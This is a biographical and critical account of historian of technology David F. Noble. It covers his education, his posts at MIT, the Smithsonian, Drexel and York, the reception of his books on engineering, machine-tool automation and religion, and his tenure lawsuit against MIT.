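# David F. Noble (1945–2010): Historian of Technology, from MIT to York University

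## Noble's education, posts and death

David Franklin Noble (1945–2010) was an American historian of technology. He argued that people in power choose the shape of machines and technical institutions, most fully in *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of how American industry automated its machine tools. He called himself a scholar, a journalist and an activist. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was a curator at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, taught at Drexel University in Philadelphia, and spent about the last twenty years of his life at York University in Toronto. He quarrelled in public with three of these four employers, and with Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, which nearly hired him in 2001.

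Most of these quarrels were about tenure or academic freedom. Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university grants after reviewing a candidate's work and can end only for serious cause. Academic freedom is the right of scholars to research, teach, publish and criticise institutions, including their own, without penalty. Universities grant tenure largely to protect academic freedom, since a professor whom the president cannot easily dismiss can criticise the president at less risk. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), the national body of academic staff associations, investigates complaints about academic freedom, including Noble's. Under the definition that CAUT (2003) applied to his case, academic freedom does not require scholars to be neutral but "makes commitment possible".

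### Miami, Florida and Rochester

Thomas Misa's *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial written for the journal *Technology and Culture*, is the fullest short account of Noble's life. Misa, a historian of technology at the University of Minnesota, had been Noble's student. He wrote affectionately but was open about his reservations.

Noble was born in New York City and grew up in Miami. Sources disagree on his birth date. York University, his last employer, gave 25 July 1945 in its death notice, *Professor David Noble was a noted academic and critical historian*. Misa put 22 July in the memorial's original title, and the Canadian Arab Federation gave the same day in a press release that the Canadian news site rabble.ca published. The 22nd is more likely, because Misa knew Noble personally and a separate organisation gave the same date. None of the three sources cites a birth record.

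Noble studied chemistry and history at the University of Florida. *David Noble, professor and advocate, dies at 65*, Kim's article in York's student newspaper, reports that he also opposed the Vietnam War there and that his older brother Henry credited him with drawing Henry into activism. Noble worked for a time as a biochemist before becoming a professor. That background must have been useful for his first book, which dealt with the chemical and electrical industries.

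Noble went to the University of Rochester, in New York State, for his doctorate, to work with Christopher Lasch, a historian who wrote for the general public and meant to influence it. By the time Lasch joined the Rochester history department in 1970, he had published two books on the radical tradition in American politics. Misa says that these books traced the ancestry of the New Left (the radical student and anti-war movement of the 1960s) and tried to steer it. Lasch became more widely known after Noble had finished his doctorate, when *The Culture of Narcissism* (1979) became a best-seller. The department was a strong place for a young radical in other ways too. Eugene Genovese, the historian of slavery, taught there, and the labour historian Herbert Gutman did so for a while. Noble's fellow students included Russell Jacoby, Leon Fink and Maurice Isserman, who all went on to write well-known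 books about American intellectuals, workers and the left.

Noble completed his dissertation, "Science and Technology in the Corporate Search for Order", in 1974. It dealt with engineers and social reform in the United States between 1900 and 1929. In 1977 he published a revised version as *America by Design*, with a foreword by his supervisor, Lasch. The publisher was Knopf, a commercial house that had also published Lasch's books. Lasch's influence on Noble's ideas is hard to determine, though Misa had the impression that the two shared a faith in the integrity of the intellect. His influence on the way Noble worked is clearer. Like Lasch, Noble wrote history as a contribution to a current political argument and addressed it to readers outside the university.

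### From MIT to York

Noble joined MIT's new programme in science, technology and society (STS), a field that studies how scientific and technical work and society affect each other. He was first a Mellon Fellow and then a tenure-track assistant professor. Russell Mokhiber and Robert Weissman, Washington journalists who interviewed him for a column, dated the start of his academic career to 1978 (Mokhiber and Weissman (1998), in *"Progress" Without People*). But Misa writes that in 1975 he shared an office at MIT with Sally Hacker, whose "insistent urging" first made him think about gender in science and technology. Both dates could be right if he became an assistant professor in 1978. That would fit Noble's remark that *America by Design*, published in 1977, got him hired at MIT and *Forces of Production* got him fired.

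Noble left MIT after it refused him tenure. From 1983 he spent two years at the Smithsonian preparing an exhibition on automation, then lost that job too. He moved next to Drexel. Little has been written about his time there, but Mokhiber and Weissman record that he had tenure at Drexel and later at York.

Sources disagree about when Noble moved to Canada. One version has him teaching at Drexel from 1986 to 1994, while Misa gives him five years at Drexel and a move to York in 1991. The earlier date has better support. Mokhiber and Weissman, who had talked to Noble, also wrote of five years at Drexel, which would run from 1986 to 1991. According to CAUT, Craig Heron, who chaired the division in which Noble taught at York, told a consultant in early 2001 that he had known Noble for about ten years. That fits a 1991 move but would not settle the date by itself, since "about" is imprecise and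 the two men could have met before they became colleagues. Noble may have kept some formal tie to Drexel until 1994, which would reconcile the two versions, but this is only a guess.

James Turk, later the executive director of CAUT, told Kim that he had persuaded Noble to apply to York. Noble taught there in social science and in the Social and Political Thought programme until he died. He also travelled a good deal as a visiting professor. Referees the consultant telephoned in 2001 remembered him from stays at the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses around 1996.

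### In the classroom

In 1979–80 Misa took Noble's evening seminar at MIT, "Technology as a Social Process", and thirty years later he still called it singular. The class read Karl Marx, the economic historian Karl Polanyi, the critic Lewis Mumford, the economist E. F. Schumacher and Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* had turned many Americans against pesticides. They also discussed Jacques Ellul, a French thinker who described modern technique as a force that had slipped out of human control, and found him "too pessimistic". That verdict fits Noble's own view that particular people choose the form machines take. Graduate students came from Harvard and Brandeis, and arguments about technological determinism (the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt) continued in the hallway afterwards.

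Misa came away believing that the critical study of technology mattered to the world. He went on to work with other members of the STS programme, and a letter from Noble helped him get into graduate school. He had reason to be grateful, but others also praised Noble. According to CAUT's summary of the comments the consultant collected in 2001, Noble's students loved him. Turk called him a good teacher. All of these people were friends, colleagues or referees whom Noble had named.

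Noble refused to grade students throughout his teaching career. His reasoning came from critical pedagogy, a school of educational thought whose proponents see the teacher's power over students as a political problem and grades as harmful. He wrote about his refusal in a 2007 essay, "Giving Up the Grade".

His dislike of online courses had the same root. He called the classroom "sacred space", a phrase Misa found quaint and entirely sincere. Noble told Mokhiber and Weissman that nobody could educate over the internet because education is "an interpersonal process". In 1998 he used neither email nor the web. Still, when the magazine *The Nation* turned down "Digital Diploma Mills", his essay attacking the commercial motives behind online teaching, he released it on the internet. The essay made him better known among university administrators than his histories had.

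### Harvey Mudd College and the Callaway Award

By then Noble was on a long visit to California. Harvey Mudd College, a small science and engineering college in Claremont, ran a visiting professorship for senior scholars of science, technology and society. Noble is the earliest visitor listed in the college's *The Hixon-Riggs Early Career Fellowship in Science and Technology Studies*, for 1997–98 and 1998–99. He kept his post at York. The editors of a magazine on university computing identified him by both jobs when they printed a shortened "Digital Diploma Mills" in Noble, Shneiderman and colleagues (1998), *Technology in Education*. They called the essay "scornful" and noted that Noble had singled out Educom, an association that promoted computing in higher education, for blame.

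Noble used the visit to organise conferences. One, with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, was about the roles of conscience and consent in the dealings of engineers, scientists and universities with corporations. The other, "Digital Diploma Mills?", was held in late April 1998. Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology who had taught in MIT's STS programme, wrote a first-hand report of it in the newsletter *NETFUTURE* (Talbott and Winner 1998).

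Judging by Winner's account, the question mark in the title was justified, because the speakers disagreed about distance learning. Mary Burgan, who led the American Association of University Professors, argued against it in her keynote, saying that it leaves students alone when they most need guidance and demanding criticism. But Casey Green, who directed campus computing for the Claremont Colleges, told the same audience that the new technology was fantastic. Lev Gonick, a dean at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, argued that public universities would use digital teaching to stretch their existing buildings and staff whether or not anyone liked it, because California expected 110,000 to 125,000 more students over fifteen years and was not going to build a new campus every year to hold them. Winner reported that almost every speaker acknowledged that online courses had real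 advantages, above all for students with jobs and families.

When the discussion reached costs, Noble drew on his research into factory automation. He said the managers and engineers he had interviewed did not want to talk about cost and efficiency, and that attempts to identify economic gains always gave ambiguous results. He expected the same to happen at universities. Christopher Oberg, an education policy analyst at the meeting, had searched the research literature and found no claim that information technology had delivered equal learning at lower cost. Oberg's finding concerned the courses and software of the 1990s, and it did not prove that there were no savings.

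Harvey Mudd's administration blocked Noble from giving the college's graduation speech, arguing that he was "anti-technology", although the college had brought him in as a senior scholar of technology and society. Noble always rejected the label. A critic of technological development is "no more 'anti-technology' than a movie critic is ...", he wrote in a passage that Misa quotes.

In 1998 he also received the Joe A. Callaway Award for Civic Courage. The actor and lecturer Joe Callaway established the prize in 1990 for people who take a public stand for truth and justice at some personal risk, according to the Shafeek Nader Trust's *About The Joe A. Callaway Award for Civic Courage*. The citation, which Noble's family and friends quoted in their statement on rabble.ca, praised him as "a singular voice" against the commercialisation of higher education. The award came from allies, since the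 trust that gives it is named after Ralph Nader's brother, and Noble had founded the National Coalition for Universities in the Public Interest with Nader and Al Meyerhoff in the 1980s. It is good evidence of his standing among American public-interest activists, but little evidence of what other historians thought of him.

### Death and obituaries

Noble died suddenly in Toronto on 27 December 2010, aged 65, from complications of pneumonia. He had entered hospital only a few days before, according to his friend the physicist Denis Rancourt, whose memorial text appears in the Institute for Social Ecology's *A Tribute to David Noble* (2011). Rancourt called him "arguably the greatest critical historian of science and technology". The institute, where Noble had lectured a couple of times, remembered him as a summer neighbour in Barnet, Vermont.

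York University described Noble as a critical historian whose work "challenged core ideas and major institutions" in business, the universities, science and technology. The family's statement contains nearly the same sentence, so one text probably borrowed from the other or both came from a common draft. York listed his posts and books and mentioned his love of music and the Vermont woods, but left out every dispute, including those with York. The family emphasised the disputes: his lawsuit against the Smithsonian, the settlement with Simon Fraser, and his charge that York had tried to silence Palestinian students and their supporters. They added that in private he was "sweet-spirited and compassionate".

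Newspapers and magazines mostly remembered Noble as an activist. History News Network's *David Noble, academic and activist, dies at 65* is an extract from the obituary in Toronto's *Globe and Mail*, which ranked him among North America's most prominent critics of corporate influence on universities and called his research on technology groundbreaking. The American *Chronicle of Higher Education* remembered him above all as an opponent of online teaching, to judge from the extract in History News Network's *David Noble, Critic of Distance Education, Dies at 65*. *York's David Noble dies*, in the Canadian newsmagazine *Maclean's*, gave his scholarship one sentence and spent most of the rest on his "several battles waged against universities". Turk, the most candid of the friends, told Kim that Noble had "lost jobs he shouldn't have lost" and was "a pain in the neck" to people who disliked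 his tactics.

York held a memorial on 26 March 2011, and YFile, the university's news bulletin, announced that the flag would fly at half-mast until 5 p.m. that day. Noble had a defamation suit pending against the university when he died, and Maclean's had expected it to reach court that year.

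## What Noble's main books argue and how they were received

Noble published seven major books between 1977 and 2005, and most of them argue against technological determinism. He thought engineers, managers and military officers usually have several workable machines to choose from, and the one they build reflects their interests. *America by Design* is about the people who make these choices, *Forces of Production* is about one of the choices, and his later books are about why everyone else goes along with them.

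### *America by Design* (1977)

Noble's first book is a history of American engineers between about 1900 and 1930. It focuses mainly on those in the electrical and chemical industries, which were the first to make scientific research a routine part of production. He claimed that these engineers remade patents, research and education to suit the large corporations they worked for. He chose engineers because he saw modern engineering as the "common medium" of scientific technology and corporate capitalism, a phrase quoted in *Technology and Capitalism*, a 1978 review in Fifth Estate.

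The engineers had personal reasons to cooperate. Once giant companies dominated their industries, few could hope to own a firm or work as independent consultants, so they had to go into management to get ahead. William Wickenden, who surveyed engineering education in the 1920s, found that two-thirds of the graduates since 1884 had gone into management. He advised ambitious engineers to "leave the engineering of materials and enter the engineering of men".

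DeSimone (1979), in *The Engineers in the Price System*, a long essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, went through Noble's evidence in detail. On patents, Noble described how General Electric (GE), Westinghouse and American Telephone & Telegraph sued rivals to drain their funds, pooled their patents, and surrounded an important patent with lesser ones to prolong its life. Companies also required researchers to sign away their inventions as a condition of employment. On education, he showed that GE was running its own school for new graduates by the 1890s, and that the University of Cincinnati began alternating classroom terms with factory work in 1907. Under MIT's Technology Plan of 1920, companies paid the institute a fee to consult its professors and use its personnel files for recruiting. Purdue's engineering dean designed student records that combined grades, test scores and character profiles,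 and Westinghouse built its own personnel system around them.

DeSimone found Noble's argument about technical education convincing but much of the rest overstated. Firms with more than $50 million in assets received 3 per cent of patents in 1916 and 17 per cent in the late 1930s, a steep rise but far from a monopoly. In the car industry, small manufacturers were the first to sponsor standard parts, to avoid depending on suppliers who each sold a unique product, so standardisation could increase competition as well as reduce it. Noble also claimed that the engineers' tests and record-keeping brought the whole university into line with business "behind [the] backs" of its professors. DeSimone wanted evidence of this outside the engineering schools, which Noble had not provided.

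The business historian Alfred Chandler called the book "an essential advance" but made two objections, which Misa reports in *David F. Noble*. He thought Noble had generalised from the science-based industries to the whole capitalist economy, and had failed to separate what a technology requires from what capitalism requires. The second objection is more serious, because a chemical plant that runs day and night needs fixed routines whoever owns it, and if that explains the routines, the owners' class interest explains much less. DeSimone preferred Chandler's own account of big business, in which giant firms lasted only where production used a lot of capital and energy and a sales organisation helped to sell the goods. That account explains why a few large companies came to control some industries but not others.

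Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of the American arms industry, admired Noble's "daring study" but found its model "a bit too neat and dramatic". He pointed out that modern management had older roots in the railways, textile mills and gun factories of the early and middle nineteenth century. W. Bernard Carlson's 1988 study examined the electrical engineering course that MIT and GE ran together. Misa lists it as an explicit critique of the idea that engineer-managers consciously "designed" American capitalism. Noble had credited the course to Magnus Alexander of GE, while Carlson wrote about Dugald Jackson, an MIT professor, and about "academic entrepreneurship". Corporations were not simply imposing their plans if professors also had their own.

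### *Forces of Production* (1984)

*Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011), Noble's second book, narrows the argument to a single technology, machine tools, which makes it much easier to test. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape, and industry needs them to make all its other machines. Most metal parts are made in small batches, for which a machine dedicated to one part would never pay for itself. After the Second World War, engineers therefore looked for a way to automate a general-purpose tool and still switch it quickly from job to job. They developed two methods, record playback and numerical control, which Noble compares in detail.

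Suppose a shop needs fifty steel brackets with a curved edge. Under record playback, a machinist reads the blueprint, clamps a blank in the machine and cuts the first bracket by hand. The machinist chooses the speeds and the depth of each cut, and watches, listens and feels for trouble. For the curve, the machinist may run a stylus along a template. A recorder stores the machine's movements on magnetic tape. The shop can then edit the tape to remove pauses for measuring and re-record any parts with mistakes. When the tape plays back, motors repeat the movements, and a less skilled worker can load the other forty-nine blanks.

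Under numerical control, a part programmer at a desk turns the blueprint for the same bracket into a mathematical description and works out the path of the cutting tool. The programmer breaks this path into hundreds or thousands of separate instructions in a number code, usually using a computer to fill in the points between. A tape carries the code to the machine, where someone tests it and corrects the programming errors before the batch runs. In theory, the operator only loads the blanks and presses the buttons.

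Record playback and numerical control both use tapes to automate cutting, but the skill comes from different people. A recorded tape contains a machinist's judgement, including habits the machinist could not put into words, and every new part requires a machinist. For numerical control, a programmer has to foresee everything and spell it out. Noble compared record playback to the reproducing piano, which recorded a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards.

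In 1972 Ralph Kuhn, a plant supervisor at Ford, traced a cast of a car's window regulator with the probe of an inspection machine, and in ten minutes he had a tape that could cut the part. For the same part, Ford's official system required a planning manuscript, coding, keypunching, computation, plotting and testing, which could take days. Ford ordered Kuhn to drop the project. Noble's account seems to rest largely on Kuhn, who was bitter about it, but the difference in time is so large that Kuhn's method would still have been faster even if he exaggerated a good deal.

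Noble's first explanation for the success of numerical control was the backing of the United States Air Force. In *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), the essay in which he first made the case, he estimated that the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter blades, had sold the Air Force the idea and then subcontracted most of the research to MIT. Few companies wanted the result. In 1955, when the only complete numerically controlled machine was in an MIT laboratory, the Air Force changed its order for stockpiled machine tools to numerically controlled ones. It committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than a hundred of them in its suppliers' factories and to paying the suppliers to learn to use them. Builders competing for this work had no reason to make cheap machines. The Air Force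 also pushed the industry into adopting MIT's programming language, APT, which could handle very complex shapes but needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers, neither of which small shops could afford.

The Air Force did have a technical reason. Its new aircraft needed parts so intricate that a tool had to move along four or five axes at once. No machinist could do this by hand, so there was no way to record it. Noble replied that the need for such parts came from a design choice. American planners wanted heavily equipped aircraft with small engines, so they had to make the structure lighter, while Soviet designers used bigger engines and simpler airframes. He gave a thrust-to-weight ratio of 0.70 for the Soviet MiG-19 and 0.38 for the American F-86. This comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because the F-86 was the older design. He argued more convincingly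 that more than 90 per cent of metalworking was within a machinist's abilities, so industry could have used record playback alongside numerical control.

His second answer was management's wish to control the shop floor. In early 1946 machinists led a strike at GE's works in Schenectady, New York, and GE had to concede a rise of eighteen and a half cents an hour. Soon afterwards, two young GE engineers, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, began to develop record playback there. By 1947 it could repeat a machinist's movements to a thousandth of an inch, but visitors from industry were not interested. One told the engineers he wanted a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do". Noble took this to mean what managers say, not what workers do. Earl Troup, who worked on both systems at GE, said that the machinist kept control of speeds and output under record playback, while management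 had it under numerical control, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?"

Noble never claimed that control was the only motive. His 1979 essay lists the practical attractions of numerical control, including savings on the templates and fixtures that shops had to make and store, and he wrote that he stressed control because other histories left it out. A critic could still say that managers want control because it raises profits, which would make his explanation an economic one. Noble's answer was that if historians treat a machine that stops workers from slowing down as just another saving, they cannot tell it apart from a gun in the hands of a company's union-busters, since both would look the same on the balance sheet. He told Multinational Monitor (1984) that direct labour made up about 10 per cent of production costs in metalworking but that 80 per cent of engineering effort went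 into reducing it. This gap suggests a motive beyond saving money, though labour may simply have been the cost that engineers knew how to cut.

Some of Noble's own evidence fits the military explanation better than the managerial one. In 1950 the Arma Corporation of Brooklyn demonstrated a numerically controlled lathe that made a piece in four minutes that had taken a skilled machinist thirty. Its designer boasted that the operator didn't need to know what the machine was going to do. Hundreds of companies inquired, but none placed an order. Arma soon turned to Navy work, so this was not a clean test, but if managers had been desperate to take control from machinists, a few would probably have bought the lathe. General Motors also bought the first Unimate robot in 1961, although workers programmed Unimates by guiding the arm through its task, which is the same method as record playback. Managers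 apparently tolerated that method where it was clearly easier.

GE's machine also had ordinary faults. It contained some two hundred electronic tubes and added its own errors to those in the template. GE showed it to companies that built machine tools, but never to the small shops that might have wanted it. Noble reported all this and still concluded that the main obstacle was the concept. He relied heavily on what GE's engineers remembered some thirty years later to explain why people turned the machine down, and the Air Force records he needed no longer existed when he began. His evidence that military money created the market is much stronger than his evidence about why private buyers rejected the machine.

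The managers did not get what they had hoped for. Castings varied, tools wore down and programs contained mistakes, so companies that had put unskilled workers on the new machines soon had to bring back skilled ones. Operators turned the speed dials down to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent, and others locked the dials, which spoiled parts.

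At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, Noble found that every operator learned programming and routinely changed programs. The factory had the same types of computer-controlled machine as GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, where only supervisors and programmers could edit a program. The metalworkers' union at Kongsberg had hired the Norwegian Computing Center to study the new systems, and a "data shop steward" examined each one for features that would let managers monitor individual workers. This is probably Noble's best evidence against determinism. It also suggests that the defeat of record playback mattered less than he made out, since a strong union could win back programming for workers even on machines that were supposed to take it from them.

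Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book, which Noble later said was the reason he lost his job at MIT. Carroll Pursell predicted in the *American Historical Review* that it would be "a classic in the field". Smith called it rich, absorbing and original, but complained that its chronology was careless and that it neglected economic explanations. The harshest review, in *Science*, came from David Brody, a labour historian who was also interested in workers' control of the shop floor. Brody pointed out that the military and corporate industry wanted different things, and said that the "dogmatism" of Noble's approach did his thesis a "disservice". The charge of dogmatism fits Noble's conclusions better than his research, because most of the evidence against his thesis comes from his own book.

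B. Kuttner, the president of a Michigan company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, raised a more practical objection in The New York Review of Books in December 1984. He wrote that about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines were in small job shops, which used them for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that he had never seen the change to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied with a 1983 industry survey that contradicted Kuttner's figure. It found that plants with more than a hundred employees owned 60 per cent of the numerically controlled equipment. But they also owned 60 per cent of all machine tools, so by then numerical control was no more concentrated in big plants than machine tools in general. Fallows agreed that Noble had exaggerated how far automation "deskills" workers,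 and called the book "a mixture of the masterful and the overstated".

Noble was a poor forecaster. In 1979 he dismissed the automatic factory as "the supreme fantasy of the industrial technocrats". In 1998 the Los Angeles Times review *Of God and the Machine* said that numerical control had improved faster than he expected, and that machines were making watches by the hundred thousand in rooms without people. This weakens his claim that the new machines would continue to need skilled operators, but not his history of why the Air Force and MIT built them.

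### *Progress Without People* (1993) and the Luddites

In a new preface to the 2011 reissue of *Forces of Production*, Noble explained that he had meant the book as a contribution to the labour movement, whose promise had "utterly vanished" by the time he finished writing. *Progress Without People*, from that gloomier period, collects his journalism on automation and his testimony to Congress. In it he defends the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

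Noble regarded the Luddites as rational opponents of particular uses of machinery. He thought later generations had distorted their history and turned their name into an insult. The book's blurb adds that jobs in the mechanised industry did not multiply for a generation, so weavers who expected the new looms to hurt them were right. Historians still disagree about what the Luddites wanted. American Scientist describes one school, associated with the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, that sees them as artisans defending a traditional way of life against the machine itself. Other historians emphasise hunger and the law, since Parliament had banned strikes and collective bargaining, and sabotage was one of the few ways left to put pressure on an employer. Noble's defence is much more convincing if this second group is right.

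He also argued that machine-breakers and strikers often delayed a new technology for years, which mattered to the people who kept their work in the meantime. Misa observed that Noble always seemed to present history as on the verge of a great turning point, whether he was writing about the Luddites or the San Francisco dockers who fought container shipping. Misa thought this made for brilliant public history but was perhaps a liability in an academic.

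Noble was called "anti-technology", and his defense of the Luddites did not help him shed the label. In reply, he compared himself to a film critic and said the label came from a dogma of progress that "allows for only orthodoxy or heresy". He wanted people to examine each technology and then decide whether and how to use it. His record supports this, since he had little patience with back-to-the-land critics such as Wendell Berry, and the technology he championed in *Forces of Production* was itself a form of automation.

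### The trilogy on religion and progress

In a footnote to *Forces of Production*, Noble postponed the question of why nearly all the people who designed these machines were men. He took it up in *A World Without Women* (1992), which traces the culture of Western science to the all-male world of the Christian clergy. *The Religion of Technology* (1997) and *Beyond the Promised Land* (2005) completed a trilogy with hardly any Marxism in it. In the last book, Noble counts Marx himself among the apostles of progress, the belief that people should put up with present hardship for a glorious future. Noble now sided with the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, with Friedrich Nietzsche, and with the global-justice protesters of his own day, who he believed were demanding justice in the present.

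*The Religion of Technology* has the clearest argument of the three. Noble argued that in the twelfth century some Christians began to see the useful arts as a way to recover the knowledge and the likeness to God that Adam had lost in the Fall. Technology became a means of salvation, and he thought it had remained one. His modern examples included American astronauts who carried Bibles and communion wafers and read from Genesis in orbit around the moon. The Los Angeles Times reviewer found this more persuasive than Noble's earlier work. But the astronauts' faith does not show that religion motivated the moon program, and the approach Noble took in *Forces of Production* would have started with who paid for it.

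Artificial intelligence was another of his cases. As the same review reports, Noble traced the hope of building a mind back to René Descartes and to George Boole, the nineteenth-century founder of mathematical logic, and found religious longing in the people who pursued it in the twentieth century. He quoted Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found the field, as saying that the builders of thinking machines would be "instruments of His will providing mansions for the souls He creates". The quotation is weak evidence, because it comes from a 1950 paper in which Turing was answering a theological objection to thinking machines. Turing said there that he accepted no part of the objection and would reply in theological terms only for the sake of argument. Noble also showed that military research had paid for much of the work on artificial intelligence.

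Misa thought academic reviewers struggled with these books. Noble had read widely in the original texts but made little use of what specialists had written about medieval and early modern history, and he moved quickly from monasteries to genetic engineering. The trilogy is also hard to reconcile with his work from the 1970s and 1980s, in which he explained technology by asking who had power and what they wanted. An inherited dream of salvation is a very different kind of cause. He could have argued that the dream makes people easier to govern, but that would have required evidence about the public as well as about astronauts and inventors.

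### *Digital Diploma Mills* (2001)

In his book on online teaching, Noble returned to the subject of the workplace, arguing that universities were automating education by distributing digitised course material without the professors who had made it. According to Daniel Luzer's obituary note in the *Washington Monthly*, Noble argued that administrators and companies with products to sell were forcing the change on professors and students while calling it inevitable. Noble saw the change as a return to mass production. He expected less prestigious universities to suffer most, because they would drift towards narrow job training and their graduates would be less employable without a broad education.

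His critics replied, with good reason, that a campus timetable shuts some students out, a point almost every speaker at his own 1998 conference had conceded. Noble's argument is also puzzling because an online course, like the record-playback technology he preferred in the machine shop, records a skilled worker's performance so that someone else can play it back after the worker has gone home. Kurt Vonnegut, who had been a publicist at GE, saw the danger early and based his novel *Player Piano* on the company's record-playback lathe. Noble thought Vonnegut had missed that a machine shop needs a new tape for every new part, so it has to keep its machinists. But a university can use the same recorded lectures for years.

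## The tenure denial at MIT and the curatorship at the Smithsonian

Noble researched *Forces of Production* while he was an assistant professor at MIT, and in it he accused MIT of stealing an independent engineer's work for an Air Force contract. He did not yet have tenure, and MIT would soon have to either grant it or make him leave.

### Two votes at MIT

In 1983 a committee drawn from several departments unanimously recommended Noble for tenure. Later that year, members of his own department voted to refuse it. This account comes from *Date Lines*, a set of short news reports by Ervin, Franklin and Goodman in the June 1987 issue of *The Progressive*. A *New York Times* reporter, quoted in Misa's *David F. Noble*, wrote instead of the school's "decision to overturn the recommendation", and added that a number of Noble's colleagues at MIT and elsewhere had publicly questioned that decision.

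The *Times* wording suggests administrators overruled the professors. In the account by Ervin and colleagues, one group of professors overruled another, which is harder to present as a university silencing its critic. Their account is probably right, because it identifies who voted, and because MIT defended itself by saying that nothing had affected "the independent judgment of the tenured faculty". The *Times* also described the first committee as one that screens candidates, so its recommendation was presumably advice. Neither account names the official who made the refusal final.

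The date is uncertain too. Andrew Fish's report on the case in MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech* (1988), dates the denial to 1984. But the Smithsonian had hired Noble by 1983, and he is unlikely to have taken a museum job if he still expected tenure. Most likely his department voted in 1983, and MIT's formal decision or the end of his appointment came in 1984. If so, his colleagues voted before *Forces of Production* came out, and his later remark that the book got him fired can't be literally true of the published version. They may have read the manuscript, however, and he had published its main argument in 1979.

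Noble said that MIT got rid of him for his left-wing politics and for criticising MIT in public, which he had often done. He had been writing in *The Nation* since the late 1970s about corporate influence on universities. Early in the year of his review, he returned to the subject in *Selling the Tree of Knowledge* (Noble, 1983), written for the magazine *Science for the People*, whose editors introduced him as a teacher at MIT. While at MIT, he also helped to found the National Coalition for Universities in the Public Interest, which campaigned against corporate control of universities.

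One of Noble's main targets was the Whitehead Institute, a private biotechnology centre that used MIT's facilities and professors but kept the commercial rights to their discoveries. He objected that private business was profiting from resources the public had created. MIT is a private university, but federal spending there supported his point. In the 1987 fiscal year the government spent about $207 million at MIT, including $45 million from the Department of Defense.

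Noble's best evidence came from depositions, which are sworn statements taken from witnesses before a trial. He said that former colleagues had called him a "vulgar Marxist", an "advocacy historian" and a Luddite. These phrases are weaker evidence than he thought, because "vulgar Marxist" may mean only that a historian explains too much by class interest, which is a judgement on his scholarship. David Brody, who had no vote at MIT, made a similar complaint in *Science* about the dogmatism of *Forces of Production*.

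Michael Piore's testimony helped Noble more. Piore, a liberal MIT economist, said that Noble's work on MIT was "like studying your mother or your father". This objection would apply to any study of MIT by one of its faculty, however good. Noble answered that MIT was the premier technical institution in the world, so a historian of technical education had every reason to study it. He thought the taboo against studying MIT was a prime example of why his colleagues had turned him down, although it is not clear that Piore had a vote.

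Paul Gray, MIT's president, replied that the review had followed MIT's usual procedures in every respect. MIT also denied that politics had played any part or that anyone had pressured the professors. Some colleagues doubted Noble's discretion, a complaint about collegiality, or how well a scholar works with colleagues. Academics disagree about whether a lack of collegiality is a fair reason to refuse an appointment. Ervin and colleagues found the faculty sharply divided over the merits of the case, with many people unwilling to discuss it.

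Gray's reply does not fully answer the charge, since a department can follow every rule and still vote against someone because its members dislike his politics. But Noble had to show that this had happened. Noam Chomsky, the linguist and MIT's best-known radical, thought Noble had been "a bit too radical" for the institute. He was certain that departments sometimes kept dissidents out, but said it was "extremely difficult to prove".

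MIT did tolerate established critics such as Chomsky. In 1988 The Tech quoted two other professors, the physicist Vera Kistiakowsky and the biologist Jonathan King, on the dangers of military influence over research. King described how people with less job security might be pressured. In February 1986 about fifteen biology professors had voted narrowly against applying for military money to train graduate students. A month later about thirty of them met and approved the application. King wrote that the head of the department, Maurice Fox, had opened the second meeting by warning that the administration would hold a refusal against the department when it next considered funds for graduate students, which put junior faculty "in a very difficult situation". Fox conceded that administrators had been unhappy with the first vote but denied that they had influenced his decision to hold another.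 The episode is not evidence about Noble's review, which took place in a different department three years earlier, but it does make his suspicions look less eccentric.

### The lawsuit and the confidential file

In September 1986 Noble, who had moved to Drexel, sued MIT for $1.5 million. His coalition paid part of the cost, and its director, Leonard Minsky, said he hoped the suit would lead to a thorough discussion of censorship by university administrators and self-censorship by professors. Noble and Minsky remained allies. In 2004 they and Nader were the keynote speakers at a student conference at the University of Ottawa. Denis Rancourt recalled, in a memorial that the Institute for Social Ecology reprinted, that Minsky urged the students to fight and Noble "simply shredded" the university's executives.

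In his suit, Noble claimed that MIT had violated his First Amendment rights by denying him tenure on political rather than academic grounds. The claim was hard to win because the First Amendment restrains governments, and MIT is a private university. Noble would have needed some further legal basis, such as a promise of academic freedom in MIT's rules.

Much of the fight was over the tenure file. Universities ask scholars inside and outside the institution to assess a candidate, and usually promise to keep their letters secret. Ervin and colleagues described Noble's case as one of the first in which a scholar challenged this secrecy and demanded a public hearing. By May 1988 he had won access to the whole file, including the evaluators' names, but he was not allowed to tell anyone what was in it. His lawyer, David Kairys, was then filing a motion in Massachusetts Superior Court to lift the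 restriction. Kairys told The Tech that the documents revealed "a major scandal" and that he had "never seen a process rigged like this".

Kairys was Noble's advocate, and the restriction he wanted to remove also kept outsiders from checking his claims. "Rigged" would be a fair word if the file showed that someone had chosen hostile referees or kept favourable letters from the people voting, but not if it contained only harsh opinions of Noble's work.

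Kairys's further claim that there was no good reason for the secrecy goes too far, because referees may be less frank if the candidate or the public can read their letters. MIT's lawyers still made this argument decades later in *Tenure*, a note on confidential evaluations from the MIT Office of the General Counsel. They wrote that MIT keeps the evaluations as secret as the law allows because it needs candid ones. They also acknowledged that in 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts had refused to let Harvard withhold the names of scholars who had evaluated an anthropologist, Kimberley Theidon.

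There is no good independent source for how Noble's suit ended. In 1998 he told two interviewers that after five years of litigation he had forced MIT to make the documents public. He said he had then given them to the American Historical Association, which spent a year reviewing them and condemned MIT for firing him. In that account he mentioned no verdict, settlement or damages.

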